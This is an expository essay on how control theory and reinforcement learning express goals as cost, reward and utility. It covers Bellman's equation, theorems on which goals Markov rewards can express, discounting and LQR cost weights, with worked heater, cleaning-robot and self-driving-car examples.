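# Cost, reward and utility: how control theory and reinforcement learning state goals, and what this assumes about agents

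## How utility, cost and reward are related

In decision and control theory, an objective is a number that someone has chosen to maximise or minimise. Control engineers, who design devices that hold an aircraft level or a furnace at temperature, usually write the objective as a cost and minimise it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, write it as a reward and maximise the total. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, write it as a utility and maximise its expected value, which is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

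Utility, cost and reward are nearly the same construction. They differ by a minus sign and a sum over time, and someone writing or judging an objective can make serious mistakes by losing track of either.

### A heater as the running example

Suppose a program reads a room's temperature once an hour and switches a heater on or off to keep the room at 20 °C. The program is the *agent*. The room, the weather and the heater make up the *environment*. The boundary between agent and environment is the limit of the program's control. The heater is outside that limit because the program can send the signal "on" but cannot guarantee that the burner lights. The *state* is the information that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next and how likely it is. In this example, the state is just the temperature. The *actions* are "on" and "off". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action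 for each state, such as "on below 20 °C, otherwise off".

For simplicity, suppose that an hour of heating raises the room by one degree and an hour without heating lowers it by one. Draughts make real rooms less predictable, and control theory and reinforcement learning write this unpredictability differently. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two notations. Control engineers usually use a deterministic rule plus a disturbance, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t$, while reinforcement learning starts from a probability distribution over next states, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The difference does not affect the definitions below.

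### The definitions, and where they came from

A *utility function* $U$ assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred option is the one with the higher expected number. For the heater, an outcome is a whole run, including all the temperatures and the fuel burnt. The modern form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms. At about the same time, Abraham Wald rebuilt statistics around a *loss function* (or cost function), which is to be made small, so that a statistician would choose a procedure by the losses its errors cause.

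Neither idea requires time steps. Time steps came with optimal control in the 1950s, when Richard Bellman and others studied systems that need continual steering. It then became natural to split the loss into a *per-step cost* $c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the heater, we can define the cost of an hour as the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20 at the start of the hour, plus 0.5 if the heater runs.

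A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number credited at one step, to be made large in total; set $r = -c$ and the heater has one. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, traces the present use of the word. Psychologists applied it mainly to external things that pleased an animal, such as food. The narrower sense, a number that arrives as a signal, seems to date from work on optimal control and operations research in the 1960s. Richard Sutton himself and Andrew Barto then built reinforcement learning around that signal, from the early 1980s on. The *return* is the total over the run,

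$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum.

If the room starts at 18 and the heater follows the rule "on below 20" for four hours, the hourly costs are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which add to 5.5. The rewards are the negatives of these costs, so the return is −5.5.

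The return corresponds to utility. A higher reward is also better, but the reward covers only one hour. Running the heater always lowers the current hour's reward by half a point, because the warmth arrives only in the next hour. A program that maximised each hour's reward separately would therefore never switch the heater on. Over the same four hours, the room would cool from 18 to 14 and the return would be −14.

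Finally, the *value function* gives the best expected return from each state; in cost language it is the "cost-to-go", the least expected cost still to come. From 18 degrees with four hours left the cost-to-go is 5, half a point better than the simple rule manages, since heating in the last hour buys warmth that nobody scores. (An engineer who dislikes that would add a terminal cost, a charge on the state in which the run ends.)

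The vocabulary is a nuisance. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in control theory "value function" means the optimal cost-to-go, whereas reinforcement learning has a value function for every policy, good or bad, and says "optimal value function" for the best. "Utility" is worse. Sutton lists it among the other names for reward, and later reports that economists call value functions "utility functions", so one word covers both a single step and everything still to come. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) prints a dictionary between the two engineering fields, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still sees a need for one. Put together and applied to the heater, the entries look like this:

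| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | The heater |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Agent | The program |
| Plant | Environment | Room, weather, heater |
| Control | Action | On or off |
| Feedback law | Policy | "On below 20, otherwise off" |
| Stage cost | Reward, sign reversed | 2.5 in the first hour |
| Accumulated cost | Return, sign reversed | 5.5 over four hours |
| Optimal cost-to-go | Optimal value, sign reversed | 5 from 18 °C with four hours left |

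### In what sense cost is the "inverse" of utility

People sometimes call cost the inverse of utility. The word is safe only if it means a reversed sign. Write $C$ for the total cost of a run. The policy with the smallest expected cost is also the policy with the largest expected negative cost:

$$\arg\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[C] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[-C].$$

Multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a reward, which is maximised instead of minimised. If a programmer changes the sign but still minimises, the program will search for the worst policy available.

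Cost is the negative of utility, $-U$, not its reciprocal, $1/U$. Taking reciprocals can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy always costs 2 and another costs 1 or 4 with equal chance. Their mean costs are 2 and 2.5, so the first is better. But if policies were chosen to maximise the mean of $1/C$, the first would score 0.5 and the second 0.625, so the second would be chosen. The ideal cost, zero, also has no reciprocal. Nor is cost an inverse function, which would map each number back to the outcome that produced it. Different outcomes can have the same cost, as when an hour with the heater off costs 1 whether it started at 19 degrees or at 21.

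Reversing the sign of a reward gives an exactly equivalent cost, but control theory and reinforcement learning usually make different assumptions about the values. Vernade and colleagues note that control engineers mostly assume that costs are positive and that the target is a state of zero cost. Rewards can be positive or negative. Sutton therefore calls the two forms equivalent only if costs can also be negative.

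Zero also matters because it can keep the total cost finite without discounting. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) let a robot that has reached its goal take a terminating action, after which it incurs zero cost forever. They complain that reinforcement learning usually gets finite totals from a discount factor that means little to an engineer, and that its rewards are often tuned until the behaviour looks right, whereas a planner would count time or energy. I take this as a complaint about practice more than about the sign, since anyone can negate a cost that measures time or energy and call it a reward.

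### Which changes of scale are harmless

Suppose policy A is a plain thermostat whose total cost for the day is always 9. Policy B relies on a weather forecast that is right half the time, and its total cost is 0 when the forecast is right and 16 when it is wrong. B's mean cost is 8, so B is better on average.

| Score to minimise | A | B, on average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 9 | 8 | B |
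| Ten times the cost, plus 5 | 95 | 85 | B |
| Cost minus 20 | −11 | −12 | B |
| Cost squared | 81 | 128 | A |

Multiplying the total $C$ by a positive number $k$ and adding a constant $b$ does not change a ranking, because $\mathbb{E}[kC + b] = k\,\mathbb{E}[C] + b$. The units and zero point of a utility or a cost are therefore arbitrary, and a total of −11 is meaningful only in comparison with another total.

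Squaring the total cost preserves the order of the single outcomes, so 0 is still better than 9, and 9 better than 16. But it stretches the gap between 9 and 16 far more than the gap between 0 and 9, and an average depends on the gaps. $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ equals the squared mean plus the variance, the usual measure of spread, which gives 81 + 0 = 81 for A and 64 + 64 = 128 for B. A designer who squares the total therefore adds a penalty for unpredictability, perhaps unintentionally. If nothing were uncertain, any transformation of the total that kept the order would leave the best choice unchanged.

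Adding costs over time raises the same problem, even without chance. Hourly costs of 5 and 0 add up to 5, which is less than the 6 from hourly costs of 3 and 3. But if each hourly cost is squared before adding, the totals are 25 and 18, so 3 and 3 has the lower total.

Adding a constant $b$ to the *total* reward never changes which policy is best, but adding it to *every step* can if the policy affects the number of steps. When all runs have the same length, each total shifts by the same amount, and in an endless discounted task every return shifts by $b/(1-\gamma)$. But suppose the heater's task ends as soon as the room reaches 20 degrees, with a reward of −1 for each hour until then. From 18 degrees, heating at once takes two hours and returns −2. Idling for two hours first lets the room cool to 16, so the run lasts six hours and returns −6. If 2 is added to every hourly reward, heating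 at once returns +2 and idling first returns +6. Each extra hour now adds 1 to the return, so the best policy is never to reach 20 degrees.

### The Bellman equation

Finding the best policy by comparing whole runs is hopeless for all but tiny problems, because the number of possible runs multiplies with every step. Bellman's way out rests on what he called the principle of optimality: the remainder of an optimal plan must itself be optimal for the state it starts from. Write $J^*(s)$ for the optimal cost-to-go and $s_1$ for the state after the first action. Then

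$$
\begin{aligned}
J^*(s) &= \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right] \\
&= \min_a \left\{ c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \dots \mid s_1] \,\middle|\, s, a\right] \right\} \\
&= \min_a \left\{ c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[J^*(s_1) \mid s,a\right] \right\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

With rewards the same steps start from the largest expected return and finish at

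$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_1) \mid s,a\right] \right\}.$$

Put $r = -c$ and $V^* = -J^*$ and one equation turns into the other.

The lowest total cost from the current state is the lowest sum, over the available actions, of this step's cost and the cost-to-go of the next state, which is the lowest total cost from there. With two hours left and the room at 19, heating has a cost of 1.5 now and 0 next hour, for a total of 1.5. Not heating has a cost of 1 now and 2 next hour, for a total of 3. Heating is therefore the better choice under the equation, even though its cost is higher this hour. Once the cost-to-go of each possible next state is known, the choice needs only a one-step comparison.

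The derivation uses two assumptions. First, the objective must be additive over time, so that the first step can be separated from the rest. A penalty based on the day's coldest hour is not additive, because it depends on the minimum temperature rather than a sum over hours. Second, the state must be *Markov*, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. If the radiator stays warm for an hour after the heater switches off, a room at 19 degrees could be about to warm or cool, so room temperature alone is no longer a Markov state. Adding the radiator's temperature to the state fixes this. The coldest-hour penalty can be handled similarly, by adding the lowest temperature so far to the state and applying the penalty at the end of the day.

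The cost form can also give control engineers a proof of stability. If costs are never negative and there is no noise or discounting, the cost-to-go along the optimal path falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. Vernade and colleagues work this out for linear systems with a quadratic cost, where the cost-to-go is also a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure whose steady decrease proves that the system settles at its target.

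### The choices in every objective

Anyone who writes an objective of this kind, whether as a cost to minimize or a reward to maximize, makes four choices, and some are easy to make by default.

The designer first chooses what to score. The heater's cost includes degrees and fuel but not damp, noise or wear on the burner, so an optimiser will accept more of any of these to get a tenth of a degree closer to the target. The designer also chooses how to combine the scores over time, which means deciding whether to discount them, whether to stop after a day or continue without end, and whether to add a charge on the final state. The third choice is how to average over chance. Designers usually take the expected value, and by that measure the forecast-driven policy B is better than a thermostat, even though B costs 16 on bad days and the thermostat never costs more than 9.

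The remaining choice is the optimiser, which matters because real optimisers are imperfect and differ a good deal even on toy problems. Georgiev and colleagues ran several methods 100 times each on a small grid maze with no randomness in its moves, all minimising the same cost. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the cost-to-go of each action from experience, never found the correct cost-to-go for every square when it always took the action that currently looked best. When it used nine moves in ten to explore, it succeeded every time. A planner that first explored and mapped the maze, then ran Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for shortest paths, was about 250 times faster than this exploring version of Q-learning. The purely greedy learner did get the cost from the starting square right, and sooner than the versions that explored more. Tests that began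 there would therefore miss its errors on other squares, which would go unnoticed until the robot was placed on one of them.

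## Checking that a goal can be written as a sum of rewards over time

All four of these choices assume that the goal can be written as a number for each step, added up over time and averaged over chance. Many goals can, but for the others, careful tuning won't make the reward correct, because every reward function ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Theorists now know fairly precisely which goals can't be written this way, and a designer can often test a goal by hand before writing any code.

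### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build an AI.

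Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, draw that inference and then ask what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions up to some point. The heater's history is a list of thermometer readings, each with the signal the program sent. One policy serves the goal better than another if the histories it produces always rank higher beyond some length.

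The reward must be Markov, which here means that it depends only on the latest *transition* (one observation together with one action). The discount factor may vary from transition to transition, so one formula covers several cases. A factor of 1 throughout gives the undiscounted sum of rewards, a constant factor below 1 gives the discounted return of the previous section, and a factor of 0 removes all later rewards from the sum, as at the end of an episode.

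### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

*Completeness* requires an agent to judge, for every pair of prospects, either that one is better or that they are equally good. Being just as happy with an apple as with a banana is consistent with this requirement, but someone violates it if they cannot say whether justice matters more than mercy and do not think them equal either.

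*Transitivity* rules out cycles. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car must prefer the train to the car.

*Independence* means that an outcome shared by two gambles, with the same probability in each, should not affect the choice between them. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a coin toss for tea or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for coffee or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.

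*Continuity* requires a break-even point. Take £100, £50 and a broken leg, in that order of preference. There must be some chance of the broken leg, perhaps one in many millions, at which a gamble between £100 and the leg is exactly as good as a certain £50. A person who turns down every such gamble, however small the risk, breaks the axiom. (Anyone who would drive across town to collect an extra £50 has probably accepted one.)

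Together, these four axioms give a utility $u$ for every whole history. We can then define the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ as the change in utility it brings, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h \cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$. This reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, but the fifth axiom removes that dependence.

*Temporal γ-indifference* says how an earlier step may affect the comparison of later ones. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible continuations and put the same transition $t$ in front of each. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

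$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The first step may shrink the gap between the two futures, but it may not reverse their order. Suppose you prefer curry to pasta for dinner. If a tiring afternoon leaves you caring half as much, still in favour of curry, then $\gamma$ is 0.5 and all is well. If curry at lunch makes you want pasta in the evening, the order has flipped and no permitted $\gamma$ will do.

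The sum of rewards now takes two lines. Set the utility of the empty history to zero, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the transition $t$ on its own. Choose $A$ to be any history $h$ and $B$ to be the empty one. The equation above becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Applying this to $h$ and repeating to the end gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3) + \dots$, which is the ordinary return when $\gamma$ is constant.

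Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar result a year earlier by adding increasingly strong conditions to the same four axioms. The first, memorylessness, requires that the past never change the ranking of futures. The value of a run then has the recursive form above, except that the multiplier can be any positive number, including one greater than 1. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the value is a plain sum. Under the strongest condition, only the start and end states count, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics, and the value of a run is the difference between two numbers, one for each of those states. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma$ can be any non-negative number. Both theorems therefore support the same practical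 test, which is whether anything that has already happened could change which of two futures is better.

Real people break several of these axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that how someone behaves when pursuing a goal is separate from what the goal is. This is a fair reply for a designer, who can decide to hold consistent preferences, but it is less useful for describing a person.

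### Goals that need memory

Some goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, even in an environment with two states and two actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of taking a different action in each state, regardless of which action is taken in which state. Suppose a robot alternates between cleaning a kitchen and a hall, and has a red cloth and a blue one. For hygiene, its owner wants it to use a different cloth in each room but does not mind which goes where.

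Write $k_R$ and $k_B$ for the rewards for red and blue in the kitchen, and $h_R$ and $h_B$ for those in the hall. A round of both rooms then earns:

| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | $k_R + h_B$ |
| Blue | Red | Yes | $k_B + h_R$ |
| Red | Red | No | $k_R + h_R$ |
| Blue | Blue | No | $k_B + h_B$ |

The two acceptable rows add up to $k_R + k_B + h_R + h_B$, and so do the two unacceptable rows. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have a higher total reward than both unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four policies tie. Discounting does not change this, because it only multiplies the hall's rewards by a constant.

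The designer could reward red in the kitchen and blue in the hall, which makes one acceptable policy the unique best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the same can be done for any policy that picks a definite action in each state, by giving a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But then the designer must already know the policy, which the optimiser is usually meant to find. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that the optimiser rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. They therefore require a reward to rank the second-best and third-best policies correctly too.

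The cleaning goal fails the fifth axiom because the better colour for the hall is whichever one the robot didn't use in the kitchen. Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state includes the last cloth used, and the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the next cloth is different, both acceptable policies earn 1 at every step and using one colour throughout earns nothing. Abel and colleagues also show that "always move in the same direction" on a grid is inexpressible, and that goal needs the last direction in the state. Adding memory makes the problem larger, however. Remembering one of two cloths doubles the number of states, and remembering the whole history is infeasible for most learning algorithms.

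Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that checks whether a reward exists for a set of acceptable policies. A policy's value is a sum of the unknown rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, so the requirement that every acceptable policy have a higher value than every unacceptable one becomes a list of linear inequalities. Standard software can solve these inequalities to find a reward or show that none exists. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the goals people actually have, but the experiment does suggest that the cleaning robot is not a rare exception. The algorithm also works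 only if the environment is known. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both.

Even with memory, some goals cannbe expressed as rewards. A designer may insist on a particular action in a state that the policy never reaches, but no reward can enforce this, because the action never affects what happens. Bowling and colleagues treat policies that produce identical histories as equally good, so on their account this is not a limitation. A designer who disagrees, perhaps because the state might come up, should give it some probability in the model.

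Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express another kind of goal, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Such goals concern what the robot could have done, which a history of what it did doesn't record. In a building with a known layout, a designer can at least approximate this one by penalising every room that has no way back.

### Limits and priorities

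Designers often want one quantity to be as good as possible while another stays within a limit. Suppose the owner of the heater wants as little discomfort as possible, provided that the fuel burnt averages no more than 10 units a day. Any plan that keeps to the limit is better than any plan that does not. The expected daily figures for four plans are:

| Plan | Discomfort | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heating | 5 | 10 |
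| Badly timed heating | 8 | 10 |
| Lavish heating | 1 | 14 |
| Heater off | 24 | 0 |

The owner prefers the steady plan to the lavish one because the lavish plan exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides each morning whether to follow the plan or leave the heater off. Steady-or-off has an average discomfort of 14.5 and burns 5 units on average, while lavish-or-off has an average discomfort of 12.5 and burns 7. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers lavish-or-off. Mixing each plan with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

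Continuity fails as well. The owner ranks steady heating first, badly timed heating second and lavish heating third, so continuity requires some mixture of steady and lavish to be exactly as good as badly timed heating. No such mixture exists, because any mixture with even a small chance of lavish burns more than 10 units on average, which makes it worse than badly timed heating. With no chance of lavish, the mixture is just steady heating, which is better.

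More memory cannot fix this, because the limit applies to an average over many possible days, and no one can tell from a single day's history whether the policy meets it. A limit on each day is easier to handle, because the designer can add the fuel burnt so far to the state and penalize any excess. However, a finite penalty only discourages the excess and does not forbid it.

An obvious substitute is to penalise each unit of fuel, but this only partly works. With a penalty of 1.2 points per unit, the totals are 17 for steady, 17.8 for lavish, 20 for badly timed and 24 for off. Steady heating correctly comes first, with the lowest total, but lavish heating comes second, ahead of a plan that keeps to the limit. An optimiser that misses the best plan may well choose lavish heating.

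Skalse and Abate prove that if one Markov reward reproduces the ranking of policies that a designer gets by combining several rewards, then the combination must amount to a weighted sum of those rewards. A single Markov reward therefore can't express limits, strict priorities or the goal of maximizing the lowest score, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about combining the utilities of individuals into one for society.

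Strict priorities are even harder to express as rewards. Suppose safety comes first and speed only breaks ties. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that some rankings of this kind cannot be expressed by any function that assigns each policy a single number, whether or not it is based on Markov rewards. Each level of safety would need its own interval of numbers to fit the different speeds, and these intervals could not overlap. But safety can take a continuum of levels, and the number line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

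Rewards made of several numbers can express more than single-number rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that such rewards can characterise every non-degenerate set of policies that pick a definite action in each state. For the cleaning robot, one total could count red cloths and the other blue cloths, with at least one of each required per round. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra expressive power always comes from breaking one of their axioms.

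### Whether one number is enough

That reply counts against rewards of several numbers only if the axioms are right, and researchers disagree about whether they are. "Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, claims that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered with "Scalar reward is not enough". Whether an agent that pursues a single number would develop abilities such as perception and language is a separate question from whether a single number can state what a designer wants. The theorems bear only on the second question, and they support Vamplew's title, at least for designers who mean their limits and priorities literally.

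Regulators do set limits on averages, and the practical course for an engineer who must comply with one is to use a method that takes the limit as a separate input. A defender of the single number can say that designers who use such limits are being irrational, because the chance of a day without heating shouldn't make lavish heating acceptable. The coin toss with the heater seems to support this objection, but knowing that a limit violates independence does little to help an engineer who has to meet it.

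*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) accepts the 2023 theorem, which Abel helped prove, but objects to treating its conditions as harmless. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan are most concerned about completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they ask what common scale anyone could use to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. A stick is not "greater" than a billiard ball until someone specifies length or mass. Anyone who writes a reward function has to put both experiences on one scale, even if no such scale exists.

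One reply to the objection that some values are incomparable is that a working system trades them off anyway. Bowling and colleagues use the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy. It will drive at some speed, and the speed implies a trade-off. But a reward function applies the same rate of trade-off in all cases, and making a trade-off in each case does not require that. Someone who considers the values incomparable can accept that the taxi must pick a speed and still deny that one rate should govern every trip.

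*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. It then makes sense to compare notations by what they can express and how easily an algorithm can use them. Markov rewards are easy for algorithms to use because they suit Bellman's equation. Other notations may express more, and Abel and Ho mention recent work on goals such as keeping a running total within a range.

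The analogy also explains why goals combine differently from behaviours. In the paper's example, a rat can plan a route to a large cheese by way of a small one on the left or a small one on the right. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight up the middle, so that it misses both small cheeses. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan. The paper overstates one result. According to its informal version of the 2021 theorem, every finite environment has some inexpressible set of acceptable policies, but an environment with one state and two actions has none.

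### Rewards on observations and utilities on worlds

All these rankings are of the agent's histories, but a designer may care about something the agent never observes. For example, an owner may want a warm room, but if the thermometer hangs by a draughty window, a reward computed from its readings depends on the temperature at the window. Bowling and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends it the reward as a separate signal.

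A utility function in decision theory applies more broadly, to whole states of the world, observed or not. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* examines whether this difference matters, since much work on AI safety uses utilities while reinforcement learning uses rewards. It does not matter for a run of fixed length. One can turn rewards into a utility by giving each world the total reward of the history it contains. To turn a utility into rewards, one can pick any reference policy and set the reward at each step to the change in expected utility, assuming the reference policy takes over from there. These rewards add up to the final expected utility minus a constant.

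The recipe can fail when runs never end. In Armstrong's counterexample, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$. Utility is 1 if the agent chooses $a$ forever and 0 if it ever chooses $b$. If the reference policy is "always $b$", expected utility is 0 after every history, because the policy will choose $b$ next. Every reward is therefore 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer $a$. This failure comes from a bad choice of reference policy. If the reference policy is "always $a$", the first $b$ earns −1 and every other action earns 0, so the undiscounted sum of rewards ranks all runs correctly.

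Armstrong also points out that the equivalence holds only for an agent that computes every probability exactly. In practice, he suggests using utilities when the designer knows the ideal outcome, and rewards when the designer knows good local moves. A reader of the post describes one danger of scoring outcomes alone. If a second world would be happier than the first, but the only way to reach it is to kill everyone in the first and replace them, then the killing is the better choice under a utility that depends only on the present state of the world. Counting the history as part of the world fixes this.

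### How to weight time

In the 2023 theorem, the preferences determine the discount $\gamma(t)$. Designers, however, usually choose the time weighting first and seldom ask what preference it implies. The standard options are a fixed horizon, a long-run average and a discounted sum.

A fixed horizon adds up rewards until a set time and suits a task with a natural end, such as a single flight. The best action then depends on how much time is left, as in the heater's last hour, so the state has to include the time left.

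A long-run average suits a machine that runs for months, but it ignores anything that happens only once. A heater that lets the room freeze for a week before it works properly has the same average as one that works from the first day. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by comparing running totals. If one policy has the higher average, its total is eventually higher too. If the averages are equal, the totals still reflect how far each policy ran ahead of that average or fell behind it, so the week of freezing counts against the first heater.

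Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, and even with a discount factor close to 1, rewards only a short time away can count for very little. At ten steps a second, a reward one minute away is 600 steps away, so a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.002, of its undiscounted value. For that reward to count half, the factor has to be about 0.9988. The factor also has to change with the clock rate. If an engineer speeds the controller up to a hundred steps a second and leaves the factor at 0.99, the program's horizon in seconds becomes a tenth as long.

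Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a discount is mathematically the same as a chance that the run stops after each step. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance per step, so a machine that takes ten steps a second would run for ten seconds on average. Designers can use this to check their choice of discount, since few of them believe their machine will stop that soon.

No fixed discount can express every reasonable preference. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) imagines a walker who follows a cliff forever along a high, middle or low path. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100.

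Suppose also that going straight down to the low path is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and that waiting one step first lowers these values to 60 and 70. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the reward $r$ for a step on the high path must satisfy $60 = r + 0.9 \times 70$, so $r = -3$. Staying there forever is then worth $-3/(1-0.9) = -30$ rather than 50. The same calculation for the middle path gives −20. Pitis derives these values, which put the two paths in the wrong order. With these numbers, the middle path comes out 10 points above the high one at every fixed discount below 1.

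A discount that varies with the state solves the problem. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 give $25 + 0.5 \times 50 = 50$ for staying and $25 + 0.5 \times 70 = 60$ for waiting a step before going down. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 also give the required values. This is the recursion of Bowling and colleagues with different values of $\gamma(t)$. Pitis also allows factors above 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Work on state-dependent discounts continues, for example in *AdaGamma* (2026).

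In the same paper, Pitis partly defends fixed discounts by proving that there is always a reward with a fixed discount that gives the best policy its true utility from every state. With this reward, the walker at the cliff correctly goes straight down, and only the inferior choice of staying up gets the wrong utility. Whether that error matters depends on how reliably the optimiser finds the best policy.

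### When a run can end early

Time weighting also determines the value of stopping. Suppose a self-driving car earns −1 for every second until it arrives, and a crash ends the run with a penalty of 50. A normal 100-second drive scores −100 and an immediate crash scores −50, so crashing gets the better score. If the designer adds 2 to the reward at every step, each second earns +1 and the drive scores +100, which is better than crashing.

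The previous section showed that adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when runs differ in length. The theorem explains why. A utility function has an arbitrary zero, but Bowling and colleagues find that the reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, which rules out adding a constant. They fix the zero by giving the empty history a utility of 0, so a step is better than no step if its reward is positive and worse if its reward is negative. A reward of −1 a second therefore means that, other things being equal, the designer would rather the run stopped than lasted another second, which makes sense if the run stops when the agent reaches its goal.

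Adding 2 to the reward for each second removes the motive to crash but rewards delay, as it did with the heater. A drive of 200 seconds now scores +200. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 1,000 is safer, because crashing then beats only drives longer than 1,000 seconds rather than any drive longer than 50. Alternatively, the designer can make every run last 200 seconds and subtract 1 for each second that the car is not at its destination. The normal drive still scores −100, but the crash now scores −250. Because all runs are equally long, adding a constant to every step is harmless again.

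Discounting can hide the problem. Suppose the car has its original reward and takes ten steps a second, with −0.1 a step and a discount factor of 0.99. The total discounted penalty for driving cannot exceed $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, however long the drive, so a crash at −50 no longer scores better than driving on. But a car that circles the block forever scores −10, while one that arrives after 100 seconds scores −9.9996. Discounting has reduced the advantage of arriving to 0.0004, which is too small for most learning algorithms to distinguish from noise.

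## Choosing the cost weights of a controller

Even when a goal can be written as a sum over time, the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each part of the sum. The standard setting for learning this is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), a controller for systems with linear dynamics and a cost made of squares. LQR has an exact solution, so we can work out what each weight does.

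### The cost and why it uses squares

Suppose the on/off heater is replaced with a unit that can heat or cool at any strength. Control engineers write the state as $x$ and the action, or input, as $u$. Here $x$ is the room's temperature minus 20, and $u$ is the number of degrees the unit adds over the next hour (negative for cooling). Then $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, and the cost of an hour is $qx_t^2 + ru_t^2$. Raising $q$ increases the penalty for temperature errors, and raising $r$ increases the penalty for heating and cooling.

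With several state variables and several inputs, $x$ and $u$ become vectors and the weights become matrices:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad J = \sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right).$$

$Q$ penalises deviations from the target and $R$ penalises control effort. If $Q$ is diagonal, the first term is $q_1x_1^2 + q_2x_2^2 + \dots$, with one weight for each variable.

Taken literally, this cost implies that one hour at 4 degrees off target is as bad as four hours at 2 degrees or sixteen hours at 1 degree. It also implies that a room that is too warm is as bad as one that is too cold by the same amount. Engineers seldom have evidence for either claim. They use squares mainly because the derivative of a square is linear, so finding the best action only requires solving linear equations. Squares are also smooth at zero, so the controller acts more gently as the error shrinks.

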